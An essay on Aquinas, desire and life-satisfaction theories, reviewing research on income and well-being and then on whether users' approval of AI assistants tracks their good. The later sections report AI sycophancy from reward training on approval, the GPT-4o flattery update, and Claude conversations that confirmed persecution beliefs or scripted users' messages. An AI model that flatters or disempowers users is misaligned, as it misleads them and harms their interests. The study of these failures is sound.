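Desire theorists disagree about the businessman. On the usual version of the theory, he was badly off because he wanted a faithful wife and did not have one. On Heathwood's version, he was not harmed, because he believed he had everything he wanted. Heathwood admits to being undecided. Ordinary speech gives some support to the view that the man was not happy. Stenberg notes that people say they thought they were happy before but now know they weren't, without necessarily meaning that they had misjudged their feelings.

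### How researchers measure life satisfaction

The American psychologist Ed Diener developed the best-known scale of life satisfaction. It has five statements, and people rate how far they agree with each, from 1 to 7:

- In most ways my life is close to my ideal.
- The conditions of my life are excellent.
- I am satisfied with my life.
- So far I have gotten the important things I want in life.
- If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing.

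The fourth statement is close to a desire theory, and the last resembles Aquinas's requirement that happiness leave nothing to desire. None of the statements covers whether the person is well informed or has formed her own values, so the scale measures satisfaction rather than what Sumner calls authentic happiness.

Large surveys often ask a single question instead. Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026) give the two main versions in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*. One is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", answered on a scale from 0 to 10. The other is the Cantril ladder, which the *World Happiness Report* uses to rank countries and which does not mention happiness or satisfaction. People imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom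 is the worst, and say which step they feel they are on at present.

Heathwood doubts that people carefully review their whole lives when they say how satisfied they are. He cites experiments by the psychologist Norbert Schwarz in which people reported greater satisfaction with their lives after finding a dime on a copy machine or watching Germany win a soccer match. But Padgett and colleagues describe the single question about life satisfaction as adequately reliable when people answer it more than once, so passing moods can explain only part of the answers.

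### What the ladder makes people think of

Nilsson and colleagues tested whether the wording of the Cantril ladder affects what people think the question is about. They recruited 1,595 adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website for research participants, and gave each person one of five versions of the question. The first was the original, the second removed the ladder, and the third also removed the words "bottom" and "top". The other two removed both the ladder and those words, and asked about the happiest or most harmonious life instead of the best possible one. The researchers excluded 14 people, nearly all for failing an attention check, which left 1,581.

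After rating their lives, participants wrote five short descriptions of what each end of the scale meant to them and said which level they would prefer to be at. The researchers used standard word lists to count the words about power or money in the descriptions of the top. They also measured how closely people's ratings of their lives followed their ratings of their own social status, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

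| Version | Participants | Words about power or money | Link with social status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ladder | 329 | 17.3% | 0.54 |
| No ladder | 361 | about 11% | 0.43 |
| No ladder, "bottom" or "top" | 298 | about 7% | 0.43 |
| Happiest life | 304 | lower than with the ladder | 0.31 |
| Most harmonious life | 289 | about 5% | 0.35 |

Without the ladder, people still mentioned money, but they wrote less about being rich and more about financial security, health, family and relationships.

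The comparison between the first two versions is the most reliable, because the researchers assigned people to them at random on the same evening. They collected answers to the other three a month later, although the groups were similar in age, sex and social status. The experiment shows that the ladder makes people think more about wealth and status, but even with the original ladder, more than four-fifths of the words had nothing to do with power or money.

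This is a problem for researchers who want people to decide for themselves what a good life is. The participants did decide, but a picture of a ladder drew their attention to two of the goods that Aquinas rejects. This effect is less of a problem for Sumner, whose theory concerns what people would endorse by their own priorities, whether or not a survey measures those priorities accurately.

Padgett and colleagues compared the two single questions in a survey of about 200,000 people in 22 countries. In every country, answers to the satisfaction question were on average more closely related than answers to the ladder question to 11 other ratings of such things as health, purpose, relationships and financial worries. The researchers had expected the ladder answers to be more closely related to the financial ratings, but in 14 countries they were less closely related. The ladder picture cannot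 explain the difference, because the survey also used it to introduce the satisfaction question. Many of the other ratings were also reports of contentment, for instance with one's friendships, so some of the agreement may only show that people answer similar questions in similar ways.

Aquinas says that everyone wants their will to be entirely satisfied, so we might expect nearly everyone to prefer a ten. In Nilsson's study, fewer than a third of those who saw the original ladder did, and their average preferred level was 8.4. The ladder may have put some of them off by making them think of wealth and power, since the average was about 8.9 without it. But ten was not the majority choice in any of the five versions, even when it stood for the happiest life. The researchers could not explain this. Some participants may have thought a ten unrealistic, which would not count against Aquinas,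 who agrees that nobody reaches perfect happiness in this life. Others may have wanted something left to strive for, as Hobbes would have predicted.

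## Evidence on whether wealth, status and pleasure leave people wanting more

Aquinas says that people who get rich come to think less of their riches and want something else. This is partly a prediction about how people feel and what they want, so surveys and experiments can provide evidence for or against it. They cannot test his main argument against wealth, which is that money is only a means to other things.

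Most studies measure whether people with more money feel better or are more satisfied with their lives. Aquinas never denied that they are, and he thought the happiness of this life requires external goods. Studies of whether the benefits of money level off at higher incomes or fade over time are more relevant to his prediction that wealth leaves people wanting more. The most relevant studies are those in which people report what they still want.

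### Whether the benefits run out

For about a decade, the usual answer was that extra income stops bringing benefits above $75,000 a year. The figure comes from *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010), which analyzed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of US residents. People said whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment, worry and sadness for much of the previous day, and they rated their lives on the Cantril ladder. The ratings rose steadily with income, while feelings improved only up to about $75,000. People with more than $120,000 rated their lives 0.23 of a step higher than people with $90,000 to $120,000, but good feelings were no more common among them.

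Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used smartphones to ask 33,391 employed American adults how they felt at that moment. The study asked about the present because people have trouble remembering yesterday's feelings accurately, and it used a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good" because feelings are even harder to sum up in a yes or no. Across 1.7 million answers, people with higher incomes felt better on average, and the improvement was as steep above $80,000 as below it.

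"Steep" here refers to proportional differences in income. The gap in well-being between households on $20,000 and $60,000 is about the same as the gap between households on $60,000 and $180,000. Each extra dollar therefore matters less the more a person has, even if well-being never plateaus.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalyzed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three reported that both men had been partly right. Among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, feelings improved with income up to about $100,000 and hardly at all beyond it. For everyone else they kept improving, and among the happiest the improvement became steeper. The Gallup questions had not detected this because people with high incomes were already giving 89% of the possible positive answers, which left little room to register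 further improvement. A dementia test has the same limitation when given to healthy people, since nearly all of them pass and it cannot show which of them is sharpest.

More recent work on the same phone data has moved the plateau upwards. The economist Bennedsen used the data to estimate where the relationship between income and feelings changes, and reported in 2024 that feelings level off at around $200,000. His equation allowed happiness to jump suddenly at that income. Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe (2026), in *Connecting the dots*, object that a small raise should not make such a difference to anyone. When they ruled out jumps, feelings kept improving past $200,000, and the best-fitting threshold was $500,000. Only 1.2% of the sample earned more than that, so the data provide very little evidence about feelings above that income.

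| Study | Data | Where feelings stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Deaton | yes-or-no questions about yesterday | about $75,000 |
| Killingsworth | phone reports of present feelings | no plateau found |
| Killingsworth and colleagues | the same reports, divided by how happy people were | about $100,000, for the least happy only |
| Bennedsen | the same reports, with a jump allowed | about $200,000 |
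| Derlin and colleagues | the same reports, with no jump allowed | possibly $300,000 to $500,000 |

All these studies compare different people at different incomes, and none follows anyone who becomes rich. The differences they find are small. Killingsworth and colleagues report that typical happiness at $15,000 and at $250,000 differs by about five points on a 100-point scale. In the Gallup data, the difference associated with having roughly four times the income was less than a third as large as the difference associated with having a headache.

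Differences in life satisfaction may be larger when the very rich are included. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires?*, Killingsworth compared his American sample with two groups from earlier studies: millionaires from several countries and people on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. People on low incomes averaged just above 4 out of 7 for life satisfaction, and the wealthy groups averaged close to 6. The gap between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between middle and low incomes. Killingsworth does not claim that money caused the whole difference, and people who are energetic or well connected may be both richer and more satisfied.

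These results count against the view that the rich are secretly miserable. Boethius sometimes writes as if they were, but Aquinas's argument doesn't require it. Aquinas does say that people despise riches once they have them, and the millionaires' average of almost 6 out of 7 seems at odds with that claim. But people can be satisfied with their lives and indifferent to their money, and the researchers didn't ask the millionaires how they felt about their wealth.

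The plateau among the least happy fits Aquinas better. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the miseries that remain at an income of $100,000 may be ones money cannot relieve, such as bereavement, heartbreak and depression. This is close to Aquinas's argument that a person can have wealth and still lack other goods that people need.

### What money does for people

If money is a means, people should benefit from it mainly through other things. Killingsworth found that people's sense of control over their lives statistically accounted for 74% of the link between income and feelings. Trouble paying bills accounted for 38%. The two figures overlap, since people who cannot pay their bills are likely to feel less in control.

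Money also seems to make other misfortunes less distressing. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, 19% of people in households with at least $3,000 a month reported sadness or worry on a day without a headache, and 38% on a day with one. In households with less than $1,000 a month, the figures were 38% and 70%. One reason may be that richer people can more easily take time off when they have a headache.

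This is roughly what Aquinas would expect, although it does not show that money is *only* a means. Someone might value their savings for the control they give and also enjoy being rich.

Killingsworth found that income made over four times as much difference to people who considered money important as to people who didn't. Low earners felt better if they thought money unimportant, and high earners felt better if they thought it important. The result for high earners doesn't contradict Aquinas's claim, in his discussion of avarice, that loving money too much fills people with needless anxiety, because people can think money important without loving it too much. Killingsworth also asked people how far they saw money as a sign of success in life, which is closer to treating it as an end. The more they did so, the worse they felt on average, and he found no income at which this attitude went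 with feeling better. That supports Aquinas, though unhappy people may be quicker to measure themselves by money.

The economist Richard Easterlin argued in 1974 that richer people are happier than their neighbors, but that countries do not necessarily become happier as they grow richer. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (2026) revisits this claim with ladder ratings from more than 150 countries. Doubling a person's income goes with a rise of 0.3 on the ladder. National income raises the ratings in poor countries whatever else the analysis includes, but in rich countries it has no significant effect of its own once the analysis includes factors such as health and social support.

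National wealth may still benefit rich countries, despite the last result. If a country spends its wealth on hospitals and people live better because they are healthier, an analysis that holds health constant will leave out that part of wealth's effect. The result still favors Aquinas's argument, because it suggests that any benefit people in rich countries get from national wealth comes through other goods.

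Padgett and colleagues compared questions about life satisfaction using the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of 22 countries. In the study's results, published from 2025 onward, people in richer countries tended to rate their lives higher but report less meaning in them than people in poorer countries. This also fits Aquinas's claim that wealth is insufficient for happiness. It does not show that wealth reduces meaning, since rich and poor countries also differ in religion, age and family size.

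### Whether the benefits wear off

People tend to get used to changes in their circumstances, which psychologists call "adaptation." Kahneman and Deaton therefore expect the pleasure of a raise to be brief. They point out that two people whose incomes differ by $100,000 may be about equally cheerful, but if the two traded places, one would be overjoyed and the other miserable, at least at first.

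To learn how long a gain in happiness from money lasts, researchers need to give people money, because comparing rich people with poor people cannot show this. Dwyer and Dunn (2022), in *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness*, studied an experiment in which two wealthy donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in seven countries. The recipients became substantially happier than a control group that got nothing. According to *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You?*, a column about the experiment, recipients in the lower-income countries gained three times as much happiness as those in the higher-income ones. Within a country, people earning $10,000 a year gained twice as much as people earning $100,000. *Inequality, well-being and the problem of the unknown*, a published comment on the experiment, notes that the effects lasted at least six months.

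*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger American experiment, which randomly assigned 1,000 people on low incomes to receive $1,000 a month for three years and a control group of 2,000 to receive $50 a month. The $1,000 payments were worth about 40% of what the recipients' households had been earning. Recipients reported greater well-being than the control group in the first year, but not in the second or third, although the payments continued.

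The two experiments are compatible, because six months is well within the period when the American recipients were also doing better. Vivalt writes in *Escaping hedonic adaptation is hard* that a one-year study might have wrongly concluded that the payments had a lasting benefit.

Vivalt considers adaptation a very strong candidate to explain the decline but says the cause could be "plenty of other things". The first payments coincided with the worst of the pandemic, when cash may have helped more than usual. Incomes rose in both groups, so the payments became a smaller share of people's income. Recipients who did more with their money also had more that could go wrong, such as a new car that somebody broke into. Some stopped working and then found it harder to get a job than they had expected.

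Another possible explanation is that recipients may have been disappointed that the money did not make a bigger difference to their lives. This is very close to Aquinas's own explanation. But well-being would also rise and then fall if Schopenhauer were right about rising expectations, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. To do that, researchers would have to ask recipients whether they had changed their minds about what money could do for them or had merely stopped noticing the money.

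Even the disappointment would be weak support for Aquinas, because the recipients had low incomes and the payments were useful but modest. A woman who still can't afford a house after two years of receiving $1,000 a month has not found out whether wealth would satisfy her.

People do not always adapt to greater wealth. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries over time, found that people's everyday feelings and satisfaction with life improved along with their country's economy. If feelings quickly returned to their earlier level, they should have improved little as economies grew. The study does not claim that growth caused the improvement. It also tracks changes in whole countries, where people may be responding to safer jobs or better public services as much as to their own pay.

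### How much money people want

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people on six continents to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and say how much money they would want in it. Unlike the studies discussed so far, theirs asked people what they still wanted, and its results bear directly on Aquinas's statement that the desire for money has no limit.

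The psychologist Paul Bain explains the method in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (2022). People who think about earning a fortune may also think about the long hours or the risks, so he and Bongiorno asked participants to choose a prize in an imaginary lottery instead. The prizes increased tenfold at each step from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world. All the prizes were equally likely, so a person who wanted as much money as possible had no reason to choose a smaller one.

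In every country, only a minority chose the maximum, from 8% in the lowest to 39% in the highest. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. Differences in economic development between countries did not explain who wanted the maximum. People who wanted it tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. They were also more common in countries where people accept inequality more readily and put more emphasis on the group.

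Aquinas's remark in the article on wealth is therefore false if it is meant to apply to everyone. His qualified version in question 30, that people want riches without limit if they take riches as their end, fits the evidence much better. It predicts that some people will have limited desires and others unlimited ones, which is what Bain and Bongiorno found. The attachment to power and success among people with unlimited desires is some sign of what they care about.

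The findings do not fit Aquinas's argument perfectly. Someone who wanted to wipe out malaria could choose $100 billion without caring about money for itself, and Bain reports that people who chose the top prize were more likely to say they would use it to help others. He doubts their stated motive, because they ranked helping others no higher among their values than other participants did. Most of the people with "limited" wants also wanted more than the modest sufficiency that Aquinas recommends. A person who needs $10 million for an ideal life has a limit, but one well above the cost of food, clothing and housing.

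A more serious difficulty with using the lottery responses against Aquinas is that his claim concerns people who already have what they wanted. Almost nobody who chose $10 million has ever had that much, and someone who expects it to be enough may find that it isn't.

From 1975 to 1991, an American survey asked people which of ten goods they had and which they wanted. The list included a vacation home, a second car, nice clothes and travel. Easterlin used the answers to argue that wants rise as fast as incomes. He said that as people got richer, they acquired more of the goods but still wanted about two more than they had.

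Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalyzed the same survey and reached a different conclusion. Easterlin had used selected parts of the data, and some of his analyses used education as a stand-in for income. Bain and Bongiorno used all 11,865 participants and their reported incomes. About a third had no unfulfilled wants on the list, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average.

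Reviewers objected that ten goods cannot include everything a person might want, as Bain recounts in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, an essay about the reception of this work. Bain calls this a double standard, since Easterlin used the same list and nobody objected. That complaint is fair, but so is the objection, because someone who has all ten goods cannot report wanting anything else, just as cheerful people in the Gallup survey could not report feeling better than cheerful. Richer people may have reported fewer unfulfilled wants partly because they already had everything on the list.

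Bain's better reply is that the survey also asked whether people wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average. Anyone who wanted a boat would have a reason to say yes to either question, but only about half of the participants did. The proportion also rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, which is hard to explain if the desire for wealth is simply part of human nature.

Aquinas could accept that people with two cars stop wanting cars, since he says that people who get what they wanted start wanting something else, which need not be for sale. But he also says that they despise what they have, whereas people who own what they want and tell an interviewer that they don't need more of it seem to be using these goods sensibly, as he recommends elsewhere.

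A study of greedy people comes closer to supporting his view that having things makes people want more. *Greed* cites samples from China, the Netherlands and the United States in which people who grew up wealthy were greedier as adults. Growing up with money may have taught them to want more of it, but they may also have learned greed from the parents who made the money. Greedy people in this research also tended to be more envious and less satisfied with their lives.

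### Reaching wealth, fame and respect

Many people change their ambitions before they achieve them, so the most telling cases are people who set out to get rich or famous and succeed. In a study published in 2009, the psychologists Christopher Niemiec, Richard Ryan and Edward Deci surveyed recent college graduates one year and two years after graduation. Progress towards personal growth, close relationships, health or helping their community was associated with better psychological health. Progress towards money, fame or an attractive image was not, and it was associated with more signs of distress.

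This evidence supports Aquinas more directly than the research on income does, because it concerns people who were getting what they had aimed for. But graduates two years out of college have had little time to become rich or famous, and the early stages of a demanding career may be stressful whether or not the rewards turn out to be worth it.

Honor contributes more to happiness when it comes from people one knows. Cameron Anderson and colleagues found in 2012 that the respect and admiration people had in their own groups, such as among classmates or friends, predicted their well-being better than their income or education did. They also followed business students through graduation and found that the students' happiness rose or fell with their standing among the people around them. In an experiment, they found that leading people to feel more or less respected changed how they rated their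 well-being.

These findings don't affect Aquinas's main argument about honor, since honor can make people happier and still be a sign of something else. They do count against the view that every external good disappoints, because the respect of a few colleagues seems to keep mattering. Aristotle's politicians, who sought honor from intelligent people who knew them, may have understood what they wanted better than a celebrity does.

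Researchers did not ask participants in these studies whether respect left them wanting more of it. Until they do, the claim that honor is never enough rests on anecdotes about ambitious people.

### Wanting and liking

Research on pleasure suggests an explanation of endless desire that neither Aquinas nor Schopenhauer considered. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that wanting something and liking it depend on partly separate systems in the brain. He measures liking by reactions such as lip-licking, which rats and human babies both show when they taste sugar. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, will not go and get food even when starving, but they still lick their lips if someone puts sugar in their mouths. Animals with unusually high dopamine levels work harder for sweet food without seeming to enjoy it more.

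Berridge and his colleagues use the distinction between wanting something and enjoying it to explain addiction. A drug can make the wanting system more and more sensitive, so that an addict craves the drug intensely but enjoys it no more than before, or even less.

An addict of this kind confirms that getting a pleasure can leave a person wanting more of it. It is harder to say that he supports Aquinas's explanation, which is that people want more because they have discovered that the good was not enough. The addict may have made no such discovery, since the change in his brain would keep him craving the drug even if it had been perfectly good. If shopping or promotions have a similar but milder effect, then wanting more of something is poor evidence about its value.

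The distinction between wanting something and enjoying it is just as much of a problem for a hedonist who argues that pleasure must be the good because everyone wants it. People may strongly want something that gives them little pleasure, so the strength of a desire does not show how much pleasure will follow. Aquinas made a similar point about bodily pleasure.

### Complete rest

A defender of Aquinas can say that all this research measures the wrong thing. Aquinas claims that no created good brings desire *completely* to rest, and no survey has included a question about that. Even someone who rates her life ten out of ten may want a holiday, or want her sister to get well. The millionaires who averaged close to 6 out of 7 fell short of the top of the scale, but lower ratings because of minor problems, such as a bad back, would be enough to explain that.

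This reply is correct but incomplete, because Aquinas himself appeals to what people learn from possessing temporal goods. If people can learn from experience that these goods are not enough, some should also be able to learn the opposite. If nothing a contented person said could count against Aquinas's claim, then the claim doesn't rest on what people learn from getting rich, and the argument about the universal good in article 8 has to support it alone.

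A retired couple with a paid-off house, good friends and enough to live on might say they only want things to go on as they are. Aquinas can't object to that desire in itself, because he thinks people who see God also want to keep what they have. He could say that the couple must sometimes worry about illness and death, and he would usually be right. But then they are troubled because the good they have will end, not because having it has disappointed them.

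## Evidence on whether users' approval of AI systems tracks their good

Sumner thinks a person's informed approval of her life determines how well it is going. Companies that make AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, collect approval of something much smaller, usually a single reply. A user clicks a thumbs-up, prefers one answer to another, or comes back the next day. The companies use these signals to help train their systems and decide which versions to release. This makes sense if people mostly approve of what is good for them.

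### How approval shapes an AI system

An AI assistant begins as a language model, a program that has learned to predict text from a very large amount of writing. Its makers then train it further. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, outline a common method, which works roughly like this:

1. People compare replies to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
2. The company uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict which replies people will like.
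3. The assistant writes replies to new questions, and the reward model scores them.
4. The company adjusts the assistant so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring replies.

The reward model scores replies that no human has read. If the people in step 1 slightly preferred answers that agreed with them, the reward model can learn that preference, and step 4 can then strengthen it in replies to all users. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests.

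Most of these choices also reflect what people like at the time. A man who asks about a rash can tell at once whether the answer is clear and kind, but he may not know for weeks whether it was right.

Companies train on more than approval. OpenAI also rewards replies for being correct, safe and consistent with its written rules for the model's behavior. But it considers approval again before a release, when it gives a new version to a small number of users in what it calls an A/B test. It looks at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they use the new version.

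### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks the clicks probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so the episode is only suggestive evidence that training on clicks produces flattery.

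The episode is better evidence that approval can fail as a check. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI's standard tests of its behavior generally looked good, although none of the tests it ran before release was designed to track sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it on the strength of the users' response, and later described this as "the wrong call". A developer that adjusts a model to raise users' approval cannot use the same approval to find out whether the adjustments have made the model too sycophantic.

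In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to block releases over problems like sycophancy even when A/B tests look good. It still considers user ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Approval is most reliable where users can check the answer themselves. For example, an assistant that gives people the wrong train times will get bad ratings.

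### Flattering advice

OpenAI did not report whether the update left anyone worse off. Cheng and colleagues come closer to measuring that in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They compared people who got advice about a conflict from a flattering AI model with people advised by one that did not flatter them. The flattered participants were less willing to repair the conflict. Yet in two studies, they rated the replies more highly, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again.

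Cheng and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the replies. The flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Suppose a man has quarreled with his sister about their mother's care, and the reply supports him without mentioning that his sister does all the night visits. He may rate it highly because nothing in it reminds him of what it leaves out.

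People do not always do what they say they are willing to do, and making peace is not always good for them. A woman whose colleague keeps taking credit for her work, for example, may be right not to apologize. But a flattering model would have supported her colleague just as warmly if he had asked. Both might have given it a thumbs-up, even though at least one would have received bad advice.

The researchers think anyone can be susceptible to this, and not only people who are vulnerable or know little about technology.

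### Conversations that users rate highly

Sharma and colleagues searched about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, which Anthropic collected over one week in December 2025, for ones that could "disempower" people. They used an automated tool designed to protect users' privacy. A conversation could disempower someone by giving them false beliefs, by leading them to make value judgments that are not really their own, or by getting them to act against their values. These criteria are close to Sumner's requirement that a person's satisfaction be informed and autonomous.

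The most common kind of severe case, a serious risk of distorting someone's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Problems were more frequent when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. In some conversations, Claude confirmed people's elaborate beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages for people to send word for word, with instructions such as how many hours to wait before replying.

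To learn how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set with user feedback from late 2024 to late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got thumbs-up more often than the baseline rate. The researchers also tested a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher, so training an assistant with it would not reliably discourage such replies.

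Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom reveals what a person did next. They also say that the high ratings could reflect a real wish to defer to someone else. That wish is often harmless. A tired father who asks which car seat to buy, and buys it, loses nothing important. People who leave feedback may also differ from those who don't.

Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and said things like "it wasn't me". A person who likes a draft can give it a thumbs-up before sending it, and any regret comes later.

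Most of the 1.5 million conversations showed no meaningful sign of disempowerment, and Anthropic describes most as helpful and productive. The high ratings for risky conversations show that approval can be a bad guide when mistakes matter a great deal, such as in conversations about a marriage or an illness, but they do not show that it usually is.

### How Claude users say they are doing

AI users can also report how their lives are going, which a rating of a single reply doesn't measure. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September for *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), and compared their answers with records of how much they used Claude. In March, just under 70% said life was going well or very well, which is close to the figure for the general public, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026).

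The table combines Faisal's figures with those in 新智元's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey.

| Measure | Positive answers in March | Correlation with deliberate use of AI (1 = perfect match) | Change by September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | about 70% | 0.17 | little |
| Capability | 92% | 0.21 | down 0.09 on a five-point scale |
| Self-knowledge | 85% | 0.36 | little |
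| Relationships | 60% | 0.29 | little |

"Deliberate use" means using AI on purpose and not out of habit. On Claude's main website, the amount of use, in minutes, days or conversations, had almost no relationship with any of the four measures, even among the heaviest users. Heavier users of Claude Code, a tool for programmers, were slightly more satisfied with their lives and felt slightly more capable than lighter users.

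This should reassure anyone who feared that heavy users were doing badly. It also weakens the case for treating continued use as a sign of benefit, since Anthropic could learn almost nothing about how people were doing from how much they used Claude. Claude may still have made a difference to them. Someone who has lost her job may use Claude all day to write applications, and it may help her a lot even though she is still less satisfied than her neighbors.

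Capability was the only measure that fell, and the statement about building new skills and knowledge fell furthest. Both reports give a drop of 0.27 for people aged 18 to 24, but Faisal applies it to capability as a whole, while 新智元 applies it to that one statement. A quarter of this age group said AI had made one of their skills worse, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over.

Growing use of Claude did not explain the decline. According to 新智元, people who used Claude more over the six months felt slightly more capable at the end. Anthropic suggests that the decline may be partly due to the time of year, since many young people start school or a new job in September and may feel less sure of themselves.

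The survey also contains some evidence that approval tracks users' good. The youngest users, who felt their skills slipping, were also the least positive about AI. Only 75% of them had a positive view of it, compared with 89% of those aged 55 and over, whose answers about building skills rose slightly. But the age groups differ in many other ways, and people can feel more capable than they are, as a student who gets help with every essay might until the exam.

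The survey has other limits, several of which Anthropic acknowledges. It cannot show whether AI affects well-being, well-being affects how people use AI, or something else affects both. Only 28% of the original participants answered the second survey. Anthropic wrote its own questions, although the public health researcher Jon-Patrick Allem said it would have been fairly easy to use established ones. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pointed out the company's conflict of interest but said the results matched his own observations. The participants were active users, so the survey missed people who had given up on Claude because it didn't help them.

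Other surveys are less encouraging. Faisal mentions a Harvard-led study from January 2026 in which daily AI users were 30% more likely to have moderate depression. This too could be because depressed people turn to AI more often.

Users describe benefits that a well-being scale could easily miss. In the interviews for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an American freelancer said Claude had helped her get the right diagnosis after more than nine years of wrong ones. Other doctors could confirm such a diagnosis, so her approval is not the only evidence that she benefited. An Israeli lawyer said using AI to review contracts saved time, but he wondered whether he was losing his ability to read by himself. He could sincerely give every review a thumbs-up and still have that worry.

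### Two weeks without AI

The best way to measure how AI affects regular users is to have some of them stop using it. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and detected messages participants sent on ChatGPT from other devices.

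Loneliness fell slightly more in the two-week group, by about 0.1 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference had grown to 0.16. People in this group also met others in person more often and felt more supported, and they spent about as much time working as the control group. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked an AI assistant. However, 42% of the comments about social life described little or no change.

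Giving up AI had no significant effect on people's mood or broader well-being, either during the experiment or two weeks later. Zhao and colleagues designed the study to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. People in the two-week group did feel more competent and more in charge of their lives at the later follow-up, but not when the two weeks ended.

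Participants knew whether they were giving up AI for one day or fourteen, which may have affected their answers. More of the control group dropped out (26%, compared with 14%), although the researchers got similar results when they adjusted for this. Everyone who took part had been willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, so the study excluded people who found it indispensable and might have been worse off without it.

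Nothing in this experiment suggests that ChatGPT gave its users bad answers. A man may get a better recipe from ChatGPT than from his sister, and the recipe may fully deserve his approval. If using ChatGPT leaves him a little lonelier, that is because he didn't phone her, and asking him about the recipe wouldn't reveal that.

### Confiding in AI companions

Many people also talk to AI for company. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and others, *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026) is about users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with AI characters. The researchers surveyed 1,131 users, 244 of whom also supplied their chat histories (刘, *你会和AI掏心掏肺吗？*, 2026). Fewer than 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but more than half described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". In over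 80% of the chat histories, users sought emotional or social support.

People who used the chatbots often and found using them meaningful had higher well-being. Among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, frequent use was associated with lower well-being, as was telling a chatbot more about private matters. So a company could not tell from how often people came back alone whether they were doing well. In 雷科技's *千万别随便跟AI掏心窝子，斯坦福研究揭露了一个扎心真相* (2026), Dora Zhao says that the makers of AI companions designed them from the start to keep people coming back.

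SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) overstates these findings when it describes confiding in a chatbot as working "in the wrong direction". Unhappy people have more troubles to confide, so those who confide more might have lower well-being even if confiding does them some good.

An experiment with nearly 300 first-semester students avoids this problem. For two weeks, some texted a student they did not know, some chatted every day with an AI companion designed to be as supportive as possible, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. According to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), only those who texted a person became less lonely. The AI companion did no better than the journal, though it did not make the students lonelier.

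The results are more favorable over shorter periods. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, written for the website of the app Veisund, describes experiments in which a short session with an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Moen also describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults, in which people who used chatbots more for company tended to become lonelier, and lonelier people tended to turn to chatbots more. A woman could therefore talk to a companion every evening because it makes her feel better and still be lonelier at the end of the year, while the company would see only that she kept coming back.

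## What Aquinas's tests imply for AI measures of user well-being

Aquinas's arguments are about what happiness consists in. A company that counts thumbs-up clicks can accept all of these arguments, because it only needs the clicks to be evidence that people are doing well, in the way that a high thermometer reading is evidence of a fever without being the fever itself.

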